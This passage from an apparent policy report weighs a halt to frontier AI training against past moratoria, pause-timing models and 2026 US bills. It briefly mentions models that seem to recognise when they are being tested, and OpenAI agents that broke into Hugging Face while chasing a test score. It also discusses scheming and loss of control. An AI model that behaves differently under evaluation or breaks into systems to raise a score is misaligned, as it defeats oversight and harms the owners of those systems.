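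An applicant could do little about either demand. The labeling and tracing rules did not exist yet, and only the Communities could adopt them. The Communities' own scientific committees had given favorable opinions on several of the delayed products, but the opinions did not lead to approvals. The five governments could block a decision by voting together, and the Commission often did not call a vote.

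The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, which led to the 2006 finding of a de facto moratorium described earlier. The panel counted the halt only up to August 2003 because that was when the WTO set up the panel. Approvals did not resume until May 2004, when the Commission authorized a variety of sweet corn.

That was more than two years before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have ended the halt. The Communities had adopted the labeling and tracing rules in September 2003, which met the five governments' stated condition. The pending case may have hastened the first approval, but its influence is difficult to separate from that of the new rules.

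The panel's main objection to the moratorium was that it had caused "undue delay" in approval procedures. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the Communities could demand strong evidence. The ruling suggests that a government is more likely to breach trade law by leaving applications undecided than by rejecting them under a published standard, although a rejection would still need a scientific basis. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had kept on particular products, because the states had not based them on proper risk assessments.

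Opposition continued after the moratorium ended. Since 2015, European Union law has let member states ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them soon did so. Like California, they could keep a restriction more easily once it no longer depended on a claim about safety.

### Flight software and one failure in a billion hours

The aviation limit mentioned earlier, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, is how US and European regulators interpret a rule that such failures must be "extremely improbable". Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware by combining the known failure rates of its components. Software, which does not wear out, fails when an unusual combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, and nobody has failure rates for undiscovered mistakes.

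In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show that software is reliable enough for life-critical uses. If a program fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it gets through t hours of testing without a failure is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that r is below one in a billion, testers need this chance to be no more than 5% when r is exactly one in a billion. That takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or around 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and a new version of the software could invalidate much of the testing.

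One possible shortcut is to have separate teams write different versions of the program and run the versions as checks on one another. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both would fail together in about one hour in 10 billion. A hundred test computers could check one version's failure rate in about four months. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that this calculation assumes independence, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the original problem. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several AI safety tests can likewise all miss the same problem.

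Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an assessor should believe after a program has passed its tests. If the assessor starts with no opinion about its failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. More generally, its chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a failure during a ten-hour flight would therefore be about 1 in 1,000. That is about 1 in 10,000 per hour, which is 100,000 times the limit. To accept the program after a realistic amount of testing, an assessor would have to be almost sure it was reliable enough before the tests began.

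Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including mathematical proofs and records of good engineering practice. They thought it could add some confidence but not nearly enough, since nobody had data linking particular ways of writing software to particular failure rates. They suggested that engineers avoid designs that need more reliability than anyone can confirm.

In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration acknowledged in its guidance that it was not feasible to assess how many errors remained in a program after development and testing. That year, regulators certified the Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands. They judged its software mainly by how the manufacturer had developed it, but continued to apply the numerical limit to the aircraft's physical systems.

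The aviation industry's software guidelines, known from 1992 as DO-178B, require the most work on software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and every part of the code back to a requirement. Their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself, and people who did not write the code must check much of the work. Following the guidelines shows that a developer worked carefully, and the regulator treats this as sufficient even though none of these steps produces a failure rate.

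The record since then has been good, but it can't prove that the limit has been met, because that would take billions of flight-hours with the same software. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed that evidence that a program matches its specification is of little help if the specification is wrong. The flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous because it let the system act on a faulty reading from a single sensor.

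### What separated the outcomes

| | California nuclear plants | Wisconsin mines | European modified crops | Flight software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | A working means of waste disposal | Clean examples of operating and closed mines | Labeling and tracing rules | A measured failure rate |
| Who could have supplied it | The federal government | Mines elsewhere, with a ten-year record | The Communities' own lawmakers | Nobody, through testing |
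| What stopped | New fission plants in the state | Permits for sulfide mines | New approvals | Nothing |
| How long | 50 years so far | Almost 20 years | Nearly 5 years | No halt |
| Outcome | Still in force | Repeal | New rules, then an adverse ruling | Evidence about development |

The quality of the evidence explains little of these outcomes. Regulators certified the aircraft even though the evidence fell short of the numerical limit by a factor of many thousands. Wisconsin's legislature voted to repeal its requirement without having been shown a clean mine. Europe's halt was the only one that ended after something close to the stated condition had been met, and the governments making that demand belonged to the body that could meet it.

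A more important factor was who had the power to relax the demand. Aviation regulators could decide for themselves what evidence to accept for software, and they did so before the question had held up any aircraft. California's Energy Commission could not, because its condition was set by statute. Although the commission gave Sundesert preliminary approval, the plant still needed a vote in the legislature. A statutory demand can therefore stay in force after the officials who apply it stop supporting it, but any later legislative majority can repeal it even if the evidence is still missing.

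Whether anyone tried to relax the demand probably depended on what people lost by waiting. California could burn gas or import electricity, and for decades too few voters felt the lack of new reactors to press for change. The pressure grew when the state adopted its clean energy goals. Aircraft manufacturers had new designs ready to sell, and regulators had reason to want them because digital controls can stop a pilot from making some dangerous maneuvers. In the European dispute, much of the cost fell on American, Canadian and Argentine exporters. They had no vote in the European Communities, but their governments could bring a case to the WTO.

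It also mattered whether a respectable substitute was available. The aviation industry already had a tradition of careful engineering to replace the missing number, and New Jersey had decades of experience with stored waste. Critics of Wisconsin's law offered the ordinary permit process, but the law's supporters did not consider that a substitute because it was already in place. This may explain why the dispute ended in outright repeal instead of a weaker test.

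These explanations fit the cases partly because there are only four. The cases also cannot show how often an unmeetable demand leads to a lasting halt. This section includes only demands that went unmet, so it omits every strict rule that an industry first called impossible and then satisfied. All four cases are also famous disputes, and a requirement that ended a small industry with little publicity might have left few records. Choosing other cases, such as US rules on vaping products or restrictions on editing the genes of human embryos, could have produced a different mix. The 14 states with nuclear restrictions do not provide 14 independent cases, because most of them were reacting to the same federal failure and states copy one another.

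### Where AI differs

An AI developer can do more to produce the missing evidence than a California utility or a Wisconsin mining company could. It can pay for research into its models' internal workings, improve its monitoring, and run new experiments in weeks. A strict requirement might push developers to produce better evidence, whereas California's law gave utilities little to do except lobby the federal government. But if the rule also stopped the training runs that some of this research depends on, developers would be in a similar position to the utilities.

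Political pressure to relax the rule would probably be much stronger than in California or Wisconsin. The AI industry is larger and richer than the mining companies that wanted to dig in Wisconsin, and a government that made it wait would worry about foreign competitors. Even a one-year halt would be a major event, because AI companies release new frontier models several times a year, whereas planning a reactor took 12 to 14 years. The aviation outcome therefore seems the most likely of the four, with regulators accepting documents about how a company trained, tested and monitored its model in place of proof that the model was safe.

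Auditing the development process would be a weaker substitute for demonstrating safety in AI than it was in aircraft. Flight software follows a written specification, and engineers can trace each part of it to a purpose. Nobody writes a frontier model's behavior line by line, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed every step of its process without learning whether the process produces safe models. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that process audits can fail even with a written specification, but regulators could ground the aircraft and have Boeing redesign the system. They could not correct the failure this way if an AI system caused a permanent loss of human control.

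A local halt on AI training protects people less than a local ban on reactors or mines. A state that bans new sulfide mines avoids acid drainage from them whatever its neighbors do, but a state or country that stopped frontier training would still be exposed to a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

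## Whether a halt to frontier training would be desirable

People can accept that no developer could meet a strict safety requirement and support the requirement anyway, because they want the halt. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. A frontier model could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.
2. Nobody can show that the chance of this is acceptably low.
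3. Waiting costs far less than the catastrophe would, and people can end the wait later.
4. A halt would make the catastrophe less likely.

The second claim has good support, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could currently show that catastrophic risk is below a strict limit. But the first two claims can't justify a halt without the others. The fourth claim matters most, because a halt that only postponed the same danger would have the drawbacks of delay and little benefit. The third mainly affects how long a halt should last.

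Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They call this unacceptable because governments impose strict safety measures on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison supports a strict limit on risk, but it is less useful for judging whether a halt would work. Closing a reactor removes its danger, while a country that stops training can still be harmed by a model built abroad.

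In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) built an economic model of the value of keeping a choice open. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. The company learns partly by scaling up and partly by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. They proved that an adaptive speed limit, a cap the regulator moves as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

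An affirmative safety requirement resembles such a cap, so the proof is a reason to prefer the requirement to a fixed-length pause. How high the cap should be depends on what the regulator initially believes about the technology. Even a cautious regulator might allow some scaling, because it also produces evidence.

Supporters add that a safety bar encourages safety research, because a company can only proceed by producing evidence that it meets the bar. Gan assumes in his model of pacing that a company normally puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. Safety knowledge would grow 2.7 times as fast if the company moved all of its computing power there during a halt, but at half the usual speed if it spent the halt serving customers instead. A plain ban on training therefore doesn't guarantee more safety research. The incentive from a safety bar weakens if companies think the bar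 is out of reach, since lobbying for repeal may then look like a better investment.

### Three positions from 2023

Nora Belrose, head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, opposed a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She put the burden of proof on its supporters, because governments don't pause most new technologies. She thought an effective global pause was unlikely and would be harmful if it happened, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. In the discussion that followed, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40% if a global pause succeeded, and the existential risk from misaligned AI at 1 to 2%. By those estimates, a global pause would do more harm than good even if it made AI perfectly safe.

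Rohin Shah, who now leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued in the same debate for a conditional pause. Development would stop when tests showed a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to do most of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help. It would resume once the developer had enough evidence that the model's abilities would not lead to harm. This is an affirmative safety requirement that takes effect only when a model reaches the dangerous level. Shah also accepted shifting the burden of proof to companies, but wasn't convinced that this implied a pause.

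Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that year that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90% if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon. Ideally, he wanted the world to pause until it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk, then pause again before the next dangerous step, a cycle he thought might last decades. Since he did not expect governments to adopt this approach, he supported companies' own conditional commitments as a compromise that people with different views of the risk could accept. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

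The case for relying on voluntary triggers has weakened since then. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026. A conditional pause also needs tests that reveal the danger in time, and some models now show signs of recognizing that they are being tested, which could make the results less reliable. A law could still use triggers if regulators had good enough tests.

### If the rest of the world keeps training

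Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to drive the least cautious researchers to laboratories elsewhere. She also expected other governments to invest more in AI while they had the chance to get ahead, and some companies to train in secret on foreign hardware. She thought a treaty was unlikely because each country would gain so much, economically and militarily, by staying out or cheating.

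Those at MIRI who support a halt largely agree about the limits of a national one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would last until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. They therefore want the agreement to cover every country. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also wants the United States and China to agree to slow down, as part of a proposal called Plan A.

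Karnofsky thought a US law that stopped training above the current frontier until someone could convincingly bound the risks would probably be good. He thought so even if enforcement was weak and other countries had made no progress, because the law would show them how seriously the United States took the danger, but he had very low confidence in this view. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was spotty and the next administration was likely to overturn it. No government has tried either approach, and the law would have to influence other countries quickly if a rival needed only months to catch up.

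*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, asks for tools to coordinate a slowdown and states that the world "may need the option to buy time". The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories did not ask for proof of safety, and the government could grant their request without stopping any training runs. Someone might sign because they wanted a halt soon, or because they wanted a way to slow down that they hoped nobody would need. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down "to survive". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The statement is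 good evidence that many insiders think the world needs a way to slow down, but weak evidence that they want to use it now.

### Computing power that builds up during a halt

Belrose also warned of a hardware overhang. If chips kept improving during a pause, developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended, and AI might advance too suddenly for people to notice and fix problems. She cited a trend in which the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase in a decade. At that rate, it would rise by only about 32% during a one-year halt. A company's total computing power would grow faster because companies also keep buying more chips, and Gan assumes that it quadruples in a year.

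Gan examined what would happen if safety research achieved nothing during a pause. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period of rapid progress still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The risk falls because the company waits while its model is fairly harmless and then has enough computing power to pass through the more dangerous levels quickly. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. A steady slowdown that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power also raises it, by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models.

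Gan's result for an early pause depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous however fast it happens, apart from the effect of time spent operating each model. Belrose would reject this assumption because she thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from sudden advances.

Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, an affirmative safety requirement offers some protection against an overhang. The rule stays in force after the first approval, so a developer with a large stock of unused chips would need evidence that the whole jump in compute is safe before using them all. That protection disappears if legislators repeal the rule under pressure, as Wisconsin's did with the state's mining law. Belrose expected such pressure once other countries started to catch up.

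### Whether safety research needs newer models

In Belrose's view, alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers notice a problem in a model, try a fix and see whether it works. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align pretty well. She argued that before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study, they did mostly theoretical work that aged badly. Shah agreed that a later pause would give researchers better models to work with, but Karnofsky thought they could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023.

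Evidence since then supports both sides. OpenAI discovered some failures only when its staff used a new model for long tasks, which is the kind of feedback Belrose had in mind. But access to stronger models hasn't given developers strong evidence that those models are safe, and monitoring has become harder. Belrose also wrote that training would almost surely discourage a model from secretly planning to kill people, because such plans don't help it earn good ratings. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to improve a test score, which suggests that harmful plans can survive training when they seem useful.

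In later comments, Belrose defended her case against the "counting argument", which holds that training will probably produce a schemer because so many possible goals would lead a model to scheme. If she is right, there is one less theoretical reason to expect scheming, but developers still lack direct evidence that their models don't scheme. Her argument about feedback is also weaker against a halt that begins now, since researchers could still study the models of late 2026.

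The best time to stop depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive, and on whether lessons from weaker models still apply to them. Gan varied both. If early lessons keep their full value, a 12-month pause works best at the start of the rapid-progress period, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period but half of the early lessons stop applying, the best time to start is just over nine months in, and the pause cuts the chance to 27%. Starting at the beginning of the period would cut it to 30%, so in this model stopping somewhat early is only slightly worse than stopping at the best time. Stopping in roughly the last month increases the risk, because the company is already operating a dangerous model and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

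Shah still prefers to plan in stages. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the transcript of a December 2025 interview, he said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and that the goal isn't "Know how to align ASI [artificial superintelligence], or else do nothing". According to a summary by Wiblin, his interviewer, Shah expects to see problems coming. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, he argued that nobody has a strong case that the companies' plans will work. A conditional pause may be enough if warnings arrive in time; otherwise, a halt has to begin before there is clear evidence of danger.

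### The cost of waiting

A halt would delay whatever later models could do for medicine and science, although people could keep using existing models. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. His calculations count only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their average remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400.

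If the only choice is to build advanced AI now or never, and people can expect to live another 40 years without it or 1,400 years if it succeeds, then building it gives them a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

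Waiting becomes more attractive if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the continuous yearly rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
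|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Even with premises that favor speed, a halt of several years can be worthwhile if the risk is high and research reduces it reasonably fast. But the formula does not support a limit as strict as 1 in 100,000, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the remaining reduction in risk long before the risk fell that low. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly and pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

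The results change greatly if future generations count. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a standard utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one. The mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*, 2026).

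Attitudes to risk also matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs existential risk against faster growth in consumption, and concludes that a benevolent planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe. For people this averse to risk, the value of extra consumption approaches a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything. The paper sets risk aversion above 1 and applies it to consumption, whereas Bostrom, when he allows for risk aversion, sets it at 0.26 and applies it to years of healthy life. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what success would bring and how much risk people would accept to get it.

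Gan measured the AI services that customers would lose if a company paused development to work on safety. In one plan, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then develops new models at the original pace and uses the rest of its computing power, which has grown much larger, for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, but they get no service for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without outside money.

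### Exempt actors and halts that never end

Belrose feared that a worldwide moratorium would lead to tyranny, assuming it would probably need some form of global government. A critic replied that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without one. Shah thought banning AI research and hardware improvements would be much easier than building a global police state, though he agreed the evidence of danger did not justify such a state. The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because chips and research are harder to track than weapons material, and MIRI's plan includes monitoring even fairly small groups of chips.

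Exemptions could concentrate power even without a global government. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. A rule with no exemptions could avoid this, but a government would then have to enforce it against its own armed forces, and rival countries would need a way to verify that it had.

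Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium could become a de facto permanent ban. The people in charge at any given time may be neither very old nor very ill, so they gain by waiting a little longer, and their successors may reason the same way. California's nuclear moratorium has lasted 50 years. Shah was less worried about a permanent halt, because other technologies could still bring progress. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay unless one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

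The danger that a halt becomes permanent therefore arises mainly if the halt is global, and the danger of foreign competition mainly if it is national. Belrose raised both kinds of objection, but she explicitly said that the one about competition applied if a global pause failed and the one about permanence if it succeeded.

### The risk, the rate of progress and coverage

Estimates of the present risk differ widely. Belrose put it at 1 to 2% in 2023. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, and a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The AI Futures Project gives an example with a 75% chance during a rapid takeoff. These figures cover different events and periods, so averaging them would make little sense.

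Nobody has measured how fast delay reduces the risk. Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgments that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of the later danger, or about 64% in a year. With that rate and a 75% starting risk, the best wait in Bostrom's model is between three and four years. That is a long halt by AI companies' standards, but much shorter than the decades that MIRI's researchers think may be necessary.

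A halt can gain less of that time if it doesn't cover all developers. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how soon another developer would catch up, and includes a ten-year global halt as an example. It compares the 64% rate with a slower rate of 10% a year.

| Who stops | Time gained | Share of the risk removed at 10% a year | Share of the risk removed at 64% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
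| The United States alone | About 6 months | 5% | 40% |
| The United States and China, without global enforcement | About 2 years | 19% | 87% |
| Every country | 10 years | 65% | More than 99% |

The table assumes that whoever builds the next frontier model uses the safety methods that others developed during the halt. If the United States stopped alone when the risk was 20%, the slower rate would reduce the risk only to about 19%, and losing the lead to a less careful developer could easily cancel that gain. The faster rate would reduce it to about 12%, which could justify a six-month delay if the developer that caught up was willing to use the new methods.

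## A moratorium in statute compared with a halt through safety standards

A legislature that wants to halt frontier training can order a halt directly, or it can set a safety standard that no developer can yet meet. By the autumn of 2026, Americans had drafted both kinds of measure. The two might stop much the same training runs at first, but they differ more in who could let training resume and on what grounds.

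### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI, and set up a licensing system to follow the pause.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, set a lower threshold, banning systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily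 modify to do so. OpenAI released Astra that same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president thought it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the earlier definition, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal. The later definition makes that harder, but a court would still have to decide which tasks to count.

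The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

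The pause could end without anyone showing that a model was safe, because officials would only have to hire staff and write rules. A president could hurry that work to restart training or neglect it to prolong the pause. Rulemaking can also be slow. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, and the agency didn't extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016. After the pause, developers would face something close to an affirmative safety requirement. Its strictness would depend on rules that nobody has written yet, and it could cause a longer halt than the pause itself.

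People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

In a press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Besides Anthropic's 2023 commitment, the release quotes Meta as saying that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Those promises were conditional, but the bill's pause would start on the day of enactment. The sponsors think the condition has already been met. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the companies build even more advanced products if their leaders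 acknowledge they are losing control.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes statements of support from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

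### Whether the bill would outlaw models already in use

The bill's clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter more than its pause. It defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits, and the ban also covers use inside a company.

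Del Schlangen (2026) argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this clause would outlaw models that leading companies already use. Schlangen's best evidence came from the sponsors, who said in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI," both of which are on the list. METR had also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen conceded that people could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but automating research is enough by itself to trigger the ban. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 and weapons, and OpenAI's on Astra and hacking, also support Schlangen's reading.

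A defense lawyer could reply that a precursor must be capable of leading to superintelligence, and that a coding assistant's help with research does not meet that test. American courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. But the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and few executives would risk prison on a disputed reading of "could lead to". The clause could therefore stop frontier work before any court had interpreted it.

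If Schlangen is right, the bill goes further than a moratorium on training, which would leave existing models in service. This clause would make it a crime to possess them. Casar would still be right that the bill would not pause all AI systems, since many narrow systems have none of the traits. The sponsors' summary also suggests that a company might be able to comply by removing dangerous capabilities under the new agency's supervision. A company could try to remove a model's knowledge of weapons, but removing its ability to do AI research would be much harder, because that ability depends on the programming skill that customers pay for.

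In November, Casar also called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. Schlangen points out that S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to specify how much of the research AI may do, while the broader bill doesn't have to because it bans the capacity altogether.

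### Aguirre's alternative

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. But he thought a permanent ban on all superhuman AI research in just one country was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people.

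Marcus suggested borrowing wording that Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had posted on X. Under Aguirre's rule, companies could keep developing narrow tools and any system they could reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could develop systems with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that there was enough alignment, control and oversight.

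Aguirre's proposal is an affirmative safety requirement on development. It calls for high assurance of "sufficient" control but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. An authority that read "sufficient" as a very low chance of catastrophe would have to refuse every frontier developer today, judging by what Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

The rule would also restrict companies that only wanted to catch up. A model equal to today's best is not significantly below the frontier, so its developer could not rely on the exemption. If the "current" frontier means the frontier at any given moment, each advance makes more models exempt. A model that needed high assurance one year could need none the next because another company had built a more capable one, even if that company was foreign and never had to prove its model safe. A statute could avoid this by fixing the frontier at a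 particular date or by counting only approved models.

Marcus preferred Aguirre's wording because it gives companies a high standard to meet, and therefore an incentive to do the research, whereas only an act of Congress could undo the Sanders-Casar ban. He is right about superintelligence, because under S. 5493 a company with excellent evidence that it could control such a system would have no one to submit that evidence to and would have to lobby for repeal. The contrast is weaker for other advanced models, because the bill's pause also leads to a system in which companies apply for approval.

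Two of Marcus's objections to the bill also apply to Aguirre's wording. If only the United States adopted it and no company could meet its standard, American developers would fall behind just as they would under a ban. An authority would also have trouble measuring "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy", which is no easier than comparing a system with human performance. Marcus's preference for Aguirre's wording therefore makes most sense if he expects some developer to meet the standard within a reasonable time.

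Aguirre may not mind a long wait. He did not consider the development of artificial general intelligence inevitable, and *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) had already proposed a way to prevent it.

Aguirre's rule also needs an agency with the power to approve or refuse models, which the United States does not have. CAISI can test models, but no statute gives it that power. An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. If Congress enacted Aguirre's wording before such a body was ready, no agency could approve developers' models, and frontier training would stop for the same administrative reason as under the Sanders-Casar pause.

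### The moratorium on data centers

Six months before S. 5493, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate. It would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data center, including one already under construction. The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, regardless of their use.

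Companies could keep training in their existing data centers, and because training methods are getting more efficient, progress could probably continue for some time without new ones. Over several years, though, companies would fall further short of the computing power they had planned for and would have to choose between training new models and serving customers.

To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that achieved three things:

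1. The federal government would review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten workers, civil rights or the future of humanity.
2. The economic gains from AI and robotics would benefit workers, through measures to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
3. New data centers would not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would create union jobs, and the communities affected could reject them.

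One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so Congress would decide whether the conditions had been met. Without that requirement, a company could start building and argue in court that Congress had done enough, and judges would have to rule on whether a new law "ensures" that workers benefit.

The conditions for lifting the moratorium would not be binding, because one Congress cannot stop another from changing a statute. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The conditions serve as a political program, and the moratorium gives the AI industry a reason to negotiate over that program.

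One condition for lifting this moratorium is approval before release, so a safety requirement would replace it, as with the pause in S. 5493. If no developer had the evidence that regulators then demanded, construction could resume while companies still could not sell new models.

### How US courts treat an indirect ban

In 1996, the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its general authority over drugs and medical devices. It planned to restrict sales and advertising to minors but leave cigarettes on the market for adults. The tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency.

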